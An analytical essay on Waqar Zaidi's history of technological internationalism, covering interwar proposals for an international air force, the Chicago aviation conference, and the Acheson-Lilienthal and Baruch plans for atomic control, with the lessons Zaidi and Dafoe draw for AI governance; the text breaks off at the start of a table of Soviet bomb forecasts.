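# Waqar Zaidi on technological internationalism and its lessons for AI governance

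## What is technological internationalism, and how was it applied to aviation?

Technological internationalism is the historian Waqar Zaidi's term, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), for a belief common among British and American supporters of international organisation between 1920 and 1950. They thought that modern machines, run by technical experts working for international bodies, could bring about a peaceful world order. They cared most about the aeroplane and, from August 1945, the atomic bomb. They generally wanted governments to hand these machines over to the League of Nations, the association of states founded in 1920 to prevent war, or later to the United Nations, rather than ban them. They expected these organisations to use the machines to keep the peace.

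Zaidi studied physics at Oxford before turning to history. He is now associate professor of history at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, chair of its humanities and social sciences department, and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to LUMS's *Dr. Waqar Zaidi*. The centre published his working paper with Allan Dafoe in 2021, when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His doctorate, which he finished at Imperial College London in 2008, covered the same two technologies and the same thirty years as the book, but included France as a third country, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *International Scholar Waqar Zaidi*. In 2011 he published an article on the aviation proposals alone, "Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization", in the *Journal of Contemporary History*. The article stops in 1945, while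 the book continues to 1950 and uses archives as well as published argument to follow the proposals through the press and public meetings and into state planning committees and think tanks such as Chatham House in London.

### Machines, experts and force

The belief took its political ideas from liberal internationalism, the older view that states should settle their conflicts and manage common affairs through international law and organisations. This view had a wide following in both countries after the First World War. Zaidi argues that it does not explain why the proposals' supporters expected so much of machines or why they meant to arm the new organisations so heavily.

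Supporters of technological internationalism thought that radio, diesel ships and airliners were drawing nations together through trade, while poison gas and bombers might destroy civilisation. Since aircraft could do either, it mattered greatly who controlled them. Supporters trusted technical experts with the task, such as aviators, officials of international bodies and scholars of the new subject of international relations. The League of Nations already had a labour office full of specialists, and adding one for aircraft seemed a small step. Zaidi sees some self-promotion in this, because those calling for expert managers were often proposing themselves for the role.

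The emphasis on weapons came from what Zaidi, following the historian David Edgerton, calls liberal militarism, which relies on advanced weapons under civilian control instead of mass armies. A country that fights with aircraft needs fewer soldiers and loses fewer of them. Supporters argued that it also avoids the militarism that a mass army brings home. The doctrine allowed attacks on civilians, so anyone who applied it to the League had to explain how a body devoted to law could bomb cities.

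Supporters explained it by describing the bombing as policing. They reasoned that a constable who uses force on a burglar is not at war with him, because the law authorises the constable to use it. If states also lived under a common law, and an international authority decided who had broken it, then force against the lawbreaker would be enforcement too, whatever the weapon. Imperial practice made this analogy seem proven, because Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) was already controlling Iraq and Waziristan, on India's north-west frontier, from the air. In *Controlling Scientific War* (2021), the book's second chapter, Zaidi argues that the apparent cheapness and success of such methods persuaded internationalists that only aircraft could give an international organisation the power to enforce its decisions. In 1934 Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, even suggested that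 the international force take over this colonial work, as Holman (2009) records in *World police for world peace*, his history of the British campaign.

Not everyone on the left accepted the comparison with police. The pacifist Helena Swanwick marvelled that mild-mannered people could discuss air bombardment as a technical means of enforcing a decision. Tom Wintringham, a communist journalist, called faith in the kindly policeman a "slightly ludicrous suburbanism", which workers who had met the police did not share. The analogy settles who may use violence but does not reduce it, and bombing a street does far more harm than arresting a burglar.

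### The fear of bombing

Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation questions at the League, did much to spread the fear of air attack with a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922. He wrote that in the next war thousands of bombers would strike at once at dockyards, factories and great cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas. This prediction reflected the theory of the "knock-out blow", which held that civilian morale would fail before armies did, so a country might collapse within days or weeks, with millions of casualties. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "The bomber will always get through". Holman points to a less familiar part of the speech, in which Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

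Early schemes required little of governments. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative who had helped to create the League of Nations, proposed that members earmark aircraft from their own air forces to crush anyone who launched a sudden air attack. The states would still own the aircraft. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall went much further. He wanted governments to disband their air forces and rely on a small international one. The international court would send it against any state that broke the peace, until that state submitted. He thought nobody would try to resist, since no other air force would exist.

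His scheme had a flaw, because a state without an air force could still own airliners, and airliners could carry bombs. Groves had seen this in 1922, when he noted how weak Britain's airlines were compared with their Continental rivals. This issue, known as the problem of convertibility, led advocates to extend their proposals from air forces to airlines. By the 1930s, almost everyone who wanted to internationalise air forces also wanted to internationalise airlines.

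Historians differ on how much the fear of bombing explains plans for an international air force. Holman ties the force's fortunes to the strength of liberal internationalism and the plausibility of the knock-out blow. Zaidi argues in his third chapter, *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), that the plans of the 1930s reflected a national enthusiasm for flying and Britain's strength in the air, as well as concern about bombing and German aviation. He seems right that fear cannot fully explain the plans. The same fear led Groves to ask for more British bombers and much of the left to ask for none, and those who proposed giving bombers to the League must also have seen value in them. Holman's account better explains the timing, since interest fell as the League failed in the late 1930s and revived in 1944 and 1945, when victory was near and rockets and atomic bombs renewed the fear.

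### The Geneva plans

The fullest official plan came from France, in the first days of the Geneva disarmament conference, which opened in February 1932. The French Delegation (1932) proposed to sort aircraft by unladen weight, leaving the figures blank for experts to fill in. States would transfer their heaviest bombers to the League, which would station them and organise their command. They could keep mid-weight bombers only if they promised them to the League for joint action against an aggressor, and the League would permanently inspect these aircraft. The lightest aircraft would stay with national air forces in all circumstances. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021), a short summary of the book, describes proposals that would have left states with only light aircraft. That description fits the bolder schemes of the time better than the French plan.

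The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals*, which the French submitted in April 1932, sets out the details for large airliners. Bodies called International Air Transport Unions would own the aircraft or pass them to international operating companies, which would take their directors and pilots from the member states in fair proportion. Governments would keep their airfields, and each country's factories would get a share of the orders. The League would have a permanent right to requisition the whole fleet, and each state would promise not to seize the aircraft on its soil.

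The French plan did not rely on promises alone, because they offer little protection against a government that has decided on war. It banned gas and incendiary weapons, and most bombing far behind the front line. A flagrant breach would count as prima facie evidence that the state had resorted to war under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, which provided for sanctions. Once the victim had notified the League, it could use its entire air force, including the bombers it had promised to the League, without waiting for a council to decide.

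Other delegations disliked the French plan. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported that the Germans called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", since it contained so little disarmament, and that the Italians joked about a conference of 57 armed states creating a 58th. Cecil himself said that it started at the wrong end. The magazine added that Washington would never put its forces at the League's disposal, and that the plan looked very like the capitalist super-army that Soviet propagandists had been warning about. In *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, the historian Thomas Davies found some support in the French Foreign Ministry's archives for the charge that the plan's designers never meant to disarm.

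The plan also depended on things that did not exist, including compulsory arbitration and an agreed definition of an aggressor. None of it would bind anyone until every party had ratified, so a single government could block it by not ratifying. By July the conference had a resolution whose measures included an "international regime" for civil aircraft above certain limits (League of Nations, 1932). Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933. When an MP asked in June 1935 about reviving the air plan, Anthony Eden replied for the government that pressing for more talks would serve no useful purpose until the powers had reached an understanding (Hansard, 1935).

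### What British campaigners wanted

Support for the idea outside government was near its peak. David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP, founded the New Commonwealth society in 1932 to campaign for an international police force, and Winston Churchill became president of its British section in 1936. Labour's 1935 manifesto promised to propose abolishing all national air forces and creating an international air police.

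In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, an internationalist who had taught international relations at the University of London, published perhaps the most influential design for a League of Nations air force. The League would own the aircraft, pay the crews and command them. The chief of staff would come from a smaller country, such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust one another's officers. The bases would also be in smaller states, where no powerful government could seize them. Noel Baker thought that a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what its governments were spending on their own air forces.

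Noel Baker's plan, the gentlest of the detailed ones, gave the force fighters but no bombers. He thought air defence was hopeless, but he assumed that national air forces would be gone and the fighters would meet only converted airliners. If a state cheated, the fighters would first destroy the aerodromes it was using. Even so, if the state kept bombing despite every warning, the League would mobilise the rest of the world's civil aircraft to bomb its cities until it stopped. Noel Baker called this a desperate last resort and doubted it would ever be needed.

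A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed to prevent war through a single airline corporation, World Airways. It would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world, answer to a directorate of transport ministers, and recruit no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. The public would buy shares at post offices. The company would not be allowed to insure its property against war, so that ordinary shareholders everywhere would lose money if fighting broke out. In a crisis, the directorate could withdraw aircraft from the countries involved, and the signatories, excluding the belligerents, could vote by a two-thirds majority to use the fleet against an aggressor.

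By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join an international air force. L.E.O. Charlton, a former RAF air commodore, concluded that the force would have to be a third larger than the biggest national one, or about 3,000 aircraft, which was three times Noel Baker's figure. He was also willing to let it bomb. Once a major power stays outside, the international force has to be able to win a war, and much of the saving that made the scheme attractive disappears.

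Several critics saw a deeper difficulty, which was that governments were unlikely to agree to such a force. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer and civil servant at the Air Ministry, said that at least Europe would have to federate first, because no nation would let the League decide on war and peace for it. Davies answered that members had already given up the free right to make war when they signed the Covenant. That was formally true, but governments had twice declined to strengthen the Covenant in the 1920s, and Spaight better predicted how they would behave. George Orwell made the same complaint against H.G. Wells in 1941, when Wells was again calling for world control of the air: "The whole question is how we are to get it."

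### Article 45

The war at first put an end to the idea, then revived it. In his fourth chapter, *Air Power for a United Nations*, Zaidi (2021) describes the coalition behind the revival, whose members wanted rather different things. In the United States, it included advocates of international law and a lobby that hoped peacekeeping would keep the enlarged wartime aircraft industry busy. In Britain, supporters envisioned Britain and the United States policing the world together, and Britain gaining influence over an integrated Europe. Even Spaight came round, and by 1944 he was recommending the bomber as the ideal weapon for suppressing aggression.

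Allied planners included an international air force in their plan for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, and the provision survives as Article 45 of the UN Charter. The article obliges members to keep air force contingents, which they continue to own, immediately available for combined action. The Security Council, helped by a committee of the great powers' chiefs of staff, decides how strong and how ready the contingents must be, within agreements that it was to negotiate with the members. The Council can order action against a state that breaks the peace unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it, so the Charter offers no remedy against a permanent member that cheats.

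Calling Article 45 an "international air force" is generous, since it is closer to Cecil's earmarked squadrons of 1922 than to Noel Baker's corps or the fleet that France wanted to transfer to Geneva. It was never put into effect because the Council and the members never concluded the agreements. Holman blames the Cold War, which set in within a few years.

### Airliners and the Chicago conference

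Commercial interest was much more visible in the parallel planning for civil aviation. *Wings for Peace*, the fifth chapter of Zaidi's 2021 book, shows British internationalists arguing for a powerful international body partly because it would protect British aviation and limit the expansion of American airlines. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and industry that the global nature of flying called for as little regulation as possible. Both sides could describe the aeroplane as a way to unite the world while supporting the policy that suited their own airlines.

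The boldest proposal came from Australia and New Zealand, which wanted an international air transport authority to own the aircraft on the main international routes and run them on behalf of all nations. According to the newspaper report *Aviation Conference*, Arthur Drakeford, the Australian air minister, said in a speech that the authority should be an organ of the planned world security organisation. That organisation would presumably have dealt with any state that cheated.

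The plan's sponsors knew it was in trouble before the debate began. In September 1944, the Australian Government cabled New Zealand's prime minister that the United States, the Soviet Union and apparently China opposed it (*Commonwealth Government to Fraser*, 1944). The conference met at Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944, with representatives of 54 nations by ICAO's count (*Proceedings of the International Civil Aviation Conference*). The Soviet Union refused to come, which weakened the meeting from the start in the view of The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944). Drakeford reported home that he had at last put the plan before what amounted to the full conference, where Brazil offered an amendment endorsing it as an objective (*Drakeford to Forde*, 1944). The delegates rejected it within days. According to the Grey River Argus' *No Global Control* (1944), the remaining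 argument was between the Americans, who wanted a body with consultative and technical functions, and the British and Canadians, who to different degrees wanted one with broad powers.

The outcome was nearer the American position. The Chicago Convention affirmed each state's sovereignty over its own airspace and left governments to trade flying rights in bilateral agreements, as Flying's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80* explains. It also led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which coordinates safety and technical standards but owns no airliners. The French memorandum of 1932 had given its Unions both administrative tasks, such as setting rules on airworthiness and licensing crews, and the economic business of owning fleets and choosing routes. ICAO took on something like the administrative role, while states and their airlines kept the economic one.

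### From the bomber to the atomic bomb

Zaidi's main historical claim is that the aeroplane and bombing laid the foundation for how internationalists responded to the atomic bomb. Zaidi finds that the argument behind the post-war campaign to control atomic energy was already twenty years old, whereas historians had generally treated the campaign as the work of scientists, prompted by the bomb itself. In 1925, 1935 and 1945, internationalists said that a revolutionary invention called for revolutionary new expertise, and they proposed an international body, staffed by experts and backed by force, to take the invention out of national hands. On this view, the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, belongs to a series of proposals that includes World Airways.

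Historians have received the book, Zaidi (2021), warmly. It won the 2022 Turriano Prize of the International Committee for the History of Technology, whose jury praised it for connecting the histories of technology and international relations. The publisher's page has endorsements from Joseph Maiolo, Adam Tooze and Jenifer Van Vleck, though these don't test the book's argument. Tooze highlights the link between the interwar years and the Cold War. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, has since written a review essay on the book and AI.

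The plans for international control of atomic energy clearly resemble the earlier plans for aviation. It is harder to show that one grew out of the other, because a physicist appalled by Hiroshima could have arrived at international ownership without having heard of Noel Baker. The best evidence for Zaidi's view that it did is that the aviation campaign was still under way when the atomic one began. Delegates signed the UN Charter, including Article 45, on 26 June 1945, six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the organisations that had lobbied for a United Nations air force were still active. Some internationalists combined the two ideas after 1945 by proposing an international air police armed with atomic bombs.

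## How was atomic energy to be placed under international control, and why did the plan fail?

The first proposals for international control of the atomic bomb came before the bomb was built. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the weapon, and to open talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr's July memorandum for Roosevelt asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that he did not explain how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen to existing bombs,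 plants and uranium.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped to run American wartime science, told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not corner the world's uranium. They wanted to share the science with everyone, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and let an international organisation carry out inspections. A year later Stimson suggested a looser arrangement, without safeguards. The Soviet Union would refrain from developing a bomb, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs.

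In November 1945 Bush proposed introducing international control in stages. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists access to basic research. UN inspections would follow, while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge. Only then would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky revised the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

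James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took this version to a conference in Moscow. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviets accepted the principle of stages there mainly in exchange for tying the planned UN commission closely to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Both sides later refused to give up the protections they sought in Moscow. The General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

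Britain supported international control while pursuing its own bomb. It had moved its bomb experts into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, and in November 1945 Prime Minister Clement Attlee joined the American and Canadian leaders in calling for the UN commission. Byrnes then bargained directly with the Soviets, which offended the British and, even more, the French, whom he had left out of the Moscow conference. Zaidi finds that by mid-1946 international control had widespread support in both Britain and the United States. The British government voted for the American plan at the UN, but it had restarted its own bomb project after Hiroshima, and it tested a bomb in October 1952.

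### The Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to lead a committee on American policy. Acheson brought in a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, taught the other members about atomic energy and drafted most of their report, which the State Department published in March.

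In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants argued that inspection alone would fail. The early steps in making fuel for a power station and for a bomb are the same, so an inspector at a lawful national plant would have to work out what the government intended to do with the product. They proposed forbidding nations to carry out the dangerous steps at all. Any uranium mine or separation plant outside international hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Advocates of internationalising airlines had made a similar argument about airliners that could carry bombs.

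An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would mine and refine all the world's uranium and thorium and own the stockpiles. It would also own the facilities that produce the two materials used in bombs: the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235. These included the American works at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The consultants also wanted the authority to research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb.

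Nations and companies would keep the safer work of doing research, producing radioactive isotopes and eventually running power stations. They would lease their fuel from the Authority, which would approve the reactor designs. A power reactor, for instance, should have no place where its operator could insert fresh uranium or thorium. The Authority's engineers would visit often to give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to notice far more than ordinary inspectors would.

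The Authority could not physically stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the Authority or the UN collapsed. A seizure would also warn other countries. Wu reports that the board estimated a country would need about a year to turn a seized plant into a significant arsenal. In that time, other countries could go to war with conventional weapons, and the plant would be their first target.

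Leaving power stations in national hands depended on "denaturing" the plutonium or uranium-235, which meant mixing in another isotope so that the fuel would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. Ordinary chemical processes could not remove the added isotope, because isotopes of one element are chemically alike. The consultants admitted that a country could remove it with a large and complex installation, and that later inventions might make even denatured fuel usable in a bomb.

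Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, gathered leading scientists from the project to review it, according to a Department of State (1946) press release of 9 April, also titled *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided, and think the planners could plausibly have known this at the time. The mistake was serious because, without denaturing, every leased power reactor would contain potential bomb fuel. The Authority would then have to run all the power stations itself or police them closely, the burden the plan was meant to avoid.

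The plan also assumed that usable uranium was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, concludes that controlling the mines was no longer workable. So even if Moscow had accepted the plan, the Authority would probably have needed a new design within about ten years.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented the official plan to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. No member of the Security Council could veto this punishment.

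Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed this addition. They conceded that their plan was only a warning device, but thought nobody could have absolute security. Baruch estimated that the plan would give between three months and a year of warning, and feared that new technology would shorten it. His position also reversed that of the United States, which had wanted a veto in the UN Charter because it would not let other countries send American forces to war.

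Much of the negotiation was about the Security Council veto, though it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out in September 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. A Soviet veto could not stop them. But by then Baruch had pressed the veto issue so hard in public that he had little room to retreat.

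Baruch's concession to private industry received less attention but did more damage to the design. The consultants wanted the Authority to do all the mining. Baruch spoke instead of its "dominion" over raw materials, which would let national and private companies mine and refine under its supervision. Because lawful mines would then exist outside the Authority, inspectors would again have to tell honest operators from dishonest ones.

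Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan. Wu's account shows that Lilienthal's board had already called a survey of raw materials the necessary first step, so the board's fairer plan had this problem too.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on 19 June, proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance, and the veto would apply to everything. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let outsiders interfere in a state's internal affairs. The Soviets eventually accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but they refused to have inspectors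 stationed permanently in the country and made almost no proposals for finding hidden plants.

### Who would go first?

No American document set a timetable for the transition. The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they thought it would suggest distrust of other nations, and did so only when Acheson's committee insisted. But the American papers reveal enough about the order of the stages to work out what each side would have risked.

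During the talks, the United States would explain the theory of atomic energy, sharing only facts that an earlier Manhattan Project review had judged safe to release. The Soviet Union would give up nothing, so it would lose only time if the United States walked out. If the Soviet Union walked out, the United States would lose a little scientific information and some diplomatic leverage.

After ratification, the Authority's geologists would start their survey. Every country would have to admit them, but the Soviet Union had more to hide. The survey would reveal where its uranium was, and perhaps how far its bomb programme had got, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and manufacturing methods. The United States could then withdraw, knowing where to find the Soviet uranium. If the Soviet Union withdrew, the United States would have lost very little and would have had a useful warning.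 Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted and then stop.

The United States would start making sacrifices when the Authority took over the plants. It would have to hand over Hanford and Oak Ridge and teach the Authority how to run them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that any such plan would probably end the American monopoly sooner. The Soviet Union would have to give up its own bomb programme and accept foreign staff. If it left after learning the methods, it could build bombs sooner, though the Americans would still have theirs. If the Americans left, they could take back the plants on their soil, while the Soviets would have lost years of work. This imbalance would shrink only as the Authority built plants outside the United States.

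The United States was to give up its bombs last, and the consultants did not say when it would stop making them or whether the UN would destroy or keep the existing ones. Bush warned Acheson's committee that the United States had demobilised so fast that the bomb was now its main source of military power, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement after the bombs had gone, the United States would face those armies without them. The Soviet Union, for its part, would have given up its secrecy and its programme, and would still face an American monopoly if the United States then refused to give up its bombs. When the Soviets asked for a date, they were told that the bombs would go once safeguards gave security to all. The UNAEC, where the Soviets were heavily outnumbered, was to judge when each stage was complete.

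Wallace had the survey in mind when he compared the American offer to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States was asking to see both immediately before deciding whether to go on playing. Meanwhile, it would keep its own much stronger hand of bombs, factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world.

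Gromyko's order of events moved the risk to the United States, which would destroy its bombs before any control system existed. The Soviets themselves recognised that nothing guaranteed a second agreement to create such a system. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

A better timetable might have shared these risks more evenly, but it would not have removed what Zaidi and Dafoe call the transparency-security trade-off. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme, inspectors would have needed access to almost the whole country, which would also have shown them where an enemy's potential bombing targets were. Inspections limited enough to keep those places secret would not have reassured Washington. The consultants hoped that ownership would make most inspection unnecessary,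 but under their plan geologists would still have needed a permanent right to return to any region.

The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack. Several American generals favoured using force before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving it an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American planners held back partly because they did not know where the targets were, which a thorough survey might have revealed.

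### The vote of December 1946

Baruch forced a decision at the end of the year. On 30 December the UNAEC adopted its first report with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported this from Lake Success in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, and a cable sent that day by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), gives the same result. Zaidi and Dafoe give the correct count but mistakenly place the final vote in the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows that the Council had only eleven members, one fewer than the count requires, and that it was still discussing the UNAEC's report in February.

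The report kept Baruch's ban on the veto but did not require international ownership of mines. Gromyko objected that control was placed outside the Security Council system, that ending the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. He did accept that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Kihss called the day a triumph for the American plan, but the triumph meant little, since a control treaty without the Soviet Union would have left out the country that most worried its authors. The Security Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC, which acknowledged a stalemate in May 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

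### Why did it fail?

Oppenheimer thought that the United States shared the blame. He described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and the history of the stages supports this view. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely agree that Baruch's team preferred no deal to making further concessions. Wu adds that the Americans relied too much on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviets needed. But a fairer offer might well have failed too. The Soviets objected to international ownership and intrusive inspection as well as to Baruch's additions, and international ownership was central to the consultants' original scheme.

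Stalin's determination to have a bomb is a stronger explanation. He was fully committed to the Soviet programme after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This suggests that Stalin's resolve was partly a response to American policy, but the United States never offered to disarm first, so it is hard to know how he would have reacted.

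The conflict over stages and inspection seems to me the most basic cause of the plan's failure, because it would have been a problem even for two governments that sincerely wanted a deal.

Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies, made each side trust the other less, so each had more to lose by going first.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the result, and they suspect that an agreement, if the two sides had reached one, might soon have broken down. In their view only very different circumstances could have brought success:

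- The Soviet Union might have settled for a junior position in the world, perhaps if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two powers might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They might have been equal in both conventional and atomic forces, which would have made an even exchange easier to find.
- Their leaders might have cared far more about the distant future, or feared an arms race far more.
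- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by a preventive strike or other coercion.

Equality of forces would have addressed the problem of stages most directly, because each side could have given up the same things at the same time. But it would not have made inspection less revealing. A preventive strike hardly belongs with the other options, because it would have replaced agreement with force.

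Lilienthal came to think that the whole approach was mistaken. He said in a lecture at Princeton in February 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, that he and others had been "obsessed with the idea of a Single Solution for the Atom". In his view, they had assumed that such a powerful bomb needed an equally sweeping answer, and had treated difficult questions of military and foreign policy as one problem. Zaidi replies that the proposals were more varied than Lilienthal remembered, and that they reflected the differing political and personal aims of the people who made them. The shift from Bohr's exchange of information to Baruch's punishments supports him. Lilienthal's description better fits the period from the spring of 1946, when the United States put its hopes in one comprehensive treaty and the UNAEC spent two years working out the details of a system whose basic principles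 Moscow had rejected.

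## What lessons do Zaidi and Dafoe draw, and does the history support them?

Zaidi and Dafoe wanted to know how people in power behave when a dangerous new technology gives them strong reasons to cooperate, and whether they put narrow interests aside. They studied the efforts to control atomic energy between 1943 and 1951. They chose atomic energy because governments saw its power at once, argued at length about what to do with it, and were soon competing over it. In a footnote, they name the attempts to control aviation, the subject of Zaidi's earlier work, as perhaps the next best comparison.

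Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole episode as a single observation. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so the failure of the talks is weak evidence about how other talks would go. They therefore pay more attention to how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. This gives many more events to learn from, but the events are not independent, because the same few people took part in most of them. The evidence is also mostly American, since historians have written less about Soviet decisions, and much of it comes from one book, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

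Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She argues that a precedent can be useful without being a template, for instance as a warning or as proof that governments once took bold ideas seriously. That seems fair, because one case can prove that something is possible, though it cannot show how often it happens or whether an untried remedy would have worked.

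Zaidi and Dafoe list nine lessons in their introduction:

1. In the right circumstances, governments may take up proposals that would normally seem naive or extreme.
2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons.
3. Realists, who think in terms of power and national interest, may support it, and it may need them to become policy.
4. Secrecy and security will be central to the debate.
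5. The public will probably have a strong influence.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive.
7. Policymakers muddle through, with poor information and an eye on domestic politics.
8. A workable agreement is hard to reach.
9. Attempts to cooperate can bring strategic, diplomatic, political and technological losses.

A tenth lesson appears only in the body of the paper: even preventive war may win support.

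### Radical plans and doubtful supporters

The history supports the claim about radical proposals, because the United States put one to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe say that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics help, and both were present in 1946. The aviation plans suggest that weaker conditions may be enough. France offered to transfer heavy bombers to the League in 1932, more than thirteen years after the First World War, when the bomber was already a familiar weapon.

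Support for such plans could change quickly. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviets nothing about the bomb until they made a real concession, such as more liberal rule at home. By June 1945 he thought the concession might be international control itself, or a settlement over Eastern Europe. In July he again wanted liberalisation first. By September he had dropped the demand and was proposing his simple covenant with Moscow.

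Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Stimson's approaching retirement may have helped, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. They advise advocates to look for officials who are about to leave. The evidence for this is thin. Their other example is Secretary of State James Byrnes. They describe his creation of a committee under Dean Acheson as one of his final acts after a demotion in December 1945, but their own appendix records that he stayed in office until January 1947.

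The history better supports Zaidi and Dafoe's case for building broad coalitions. Byrnes kept powerful but sceptical members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy in late 1945, and they undermined it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report fared better because the State Department, New Deal liberals and many atomic scientists backed it. That coalition made the report the basis of American policy, although it could not stop Bernard Baruch from rewriting the terms.

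Baruch and Truman were the realists whose support mattered most, and neither was strongly committed. Truman was interested in early 1946 but gave up by the middle of the year, after deciding that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Some realists expected to gain even if the talks failed, because they could then blame Moscow.

General Groves of the Manhattan Project set a very high standard for any agreement. According to Time, he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that inspectors must be able to go "into every man's house", and that the country should keep making bombs until an international policy worked. Someone with this view could sincerely favour control in principle and still reject every agreement on offer. Realists did make international control official policy, as Zaidi and Dafoe say, but the case gives little reason to expect them to make the compromises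 an agreement needs.

### Groves and the uses of secrecy

Groves gained much of his influence by controlling who knew what. He began by building factories for atomic fuel, then took over research, weapon design, security and intelligence, and eventually helped plan the bombing missions and advised on foreign policy. He won arguments by pointing out that his critics lacked the facts, which his own rules often kept from them. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium and build a bomb fairly soon, but the project's strict limits on sharing information between groups stifled their objections.

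Groves disagreed partly because he was secretly buying up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of world uranium output. He regarded this as a state secret, so few people could question the conclusions he drew from it.

His forecasts of a Soviet bomb were badly wrong. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, from November 1945 onwards he usually said it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects a range of American predictions, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces those of the Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's analytical branch.

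| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | In 7 to 10 years, at a peacetime pace |
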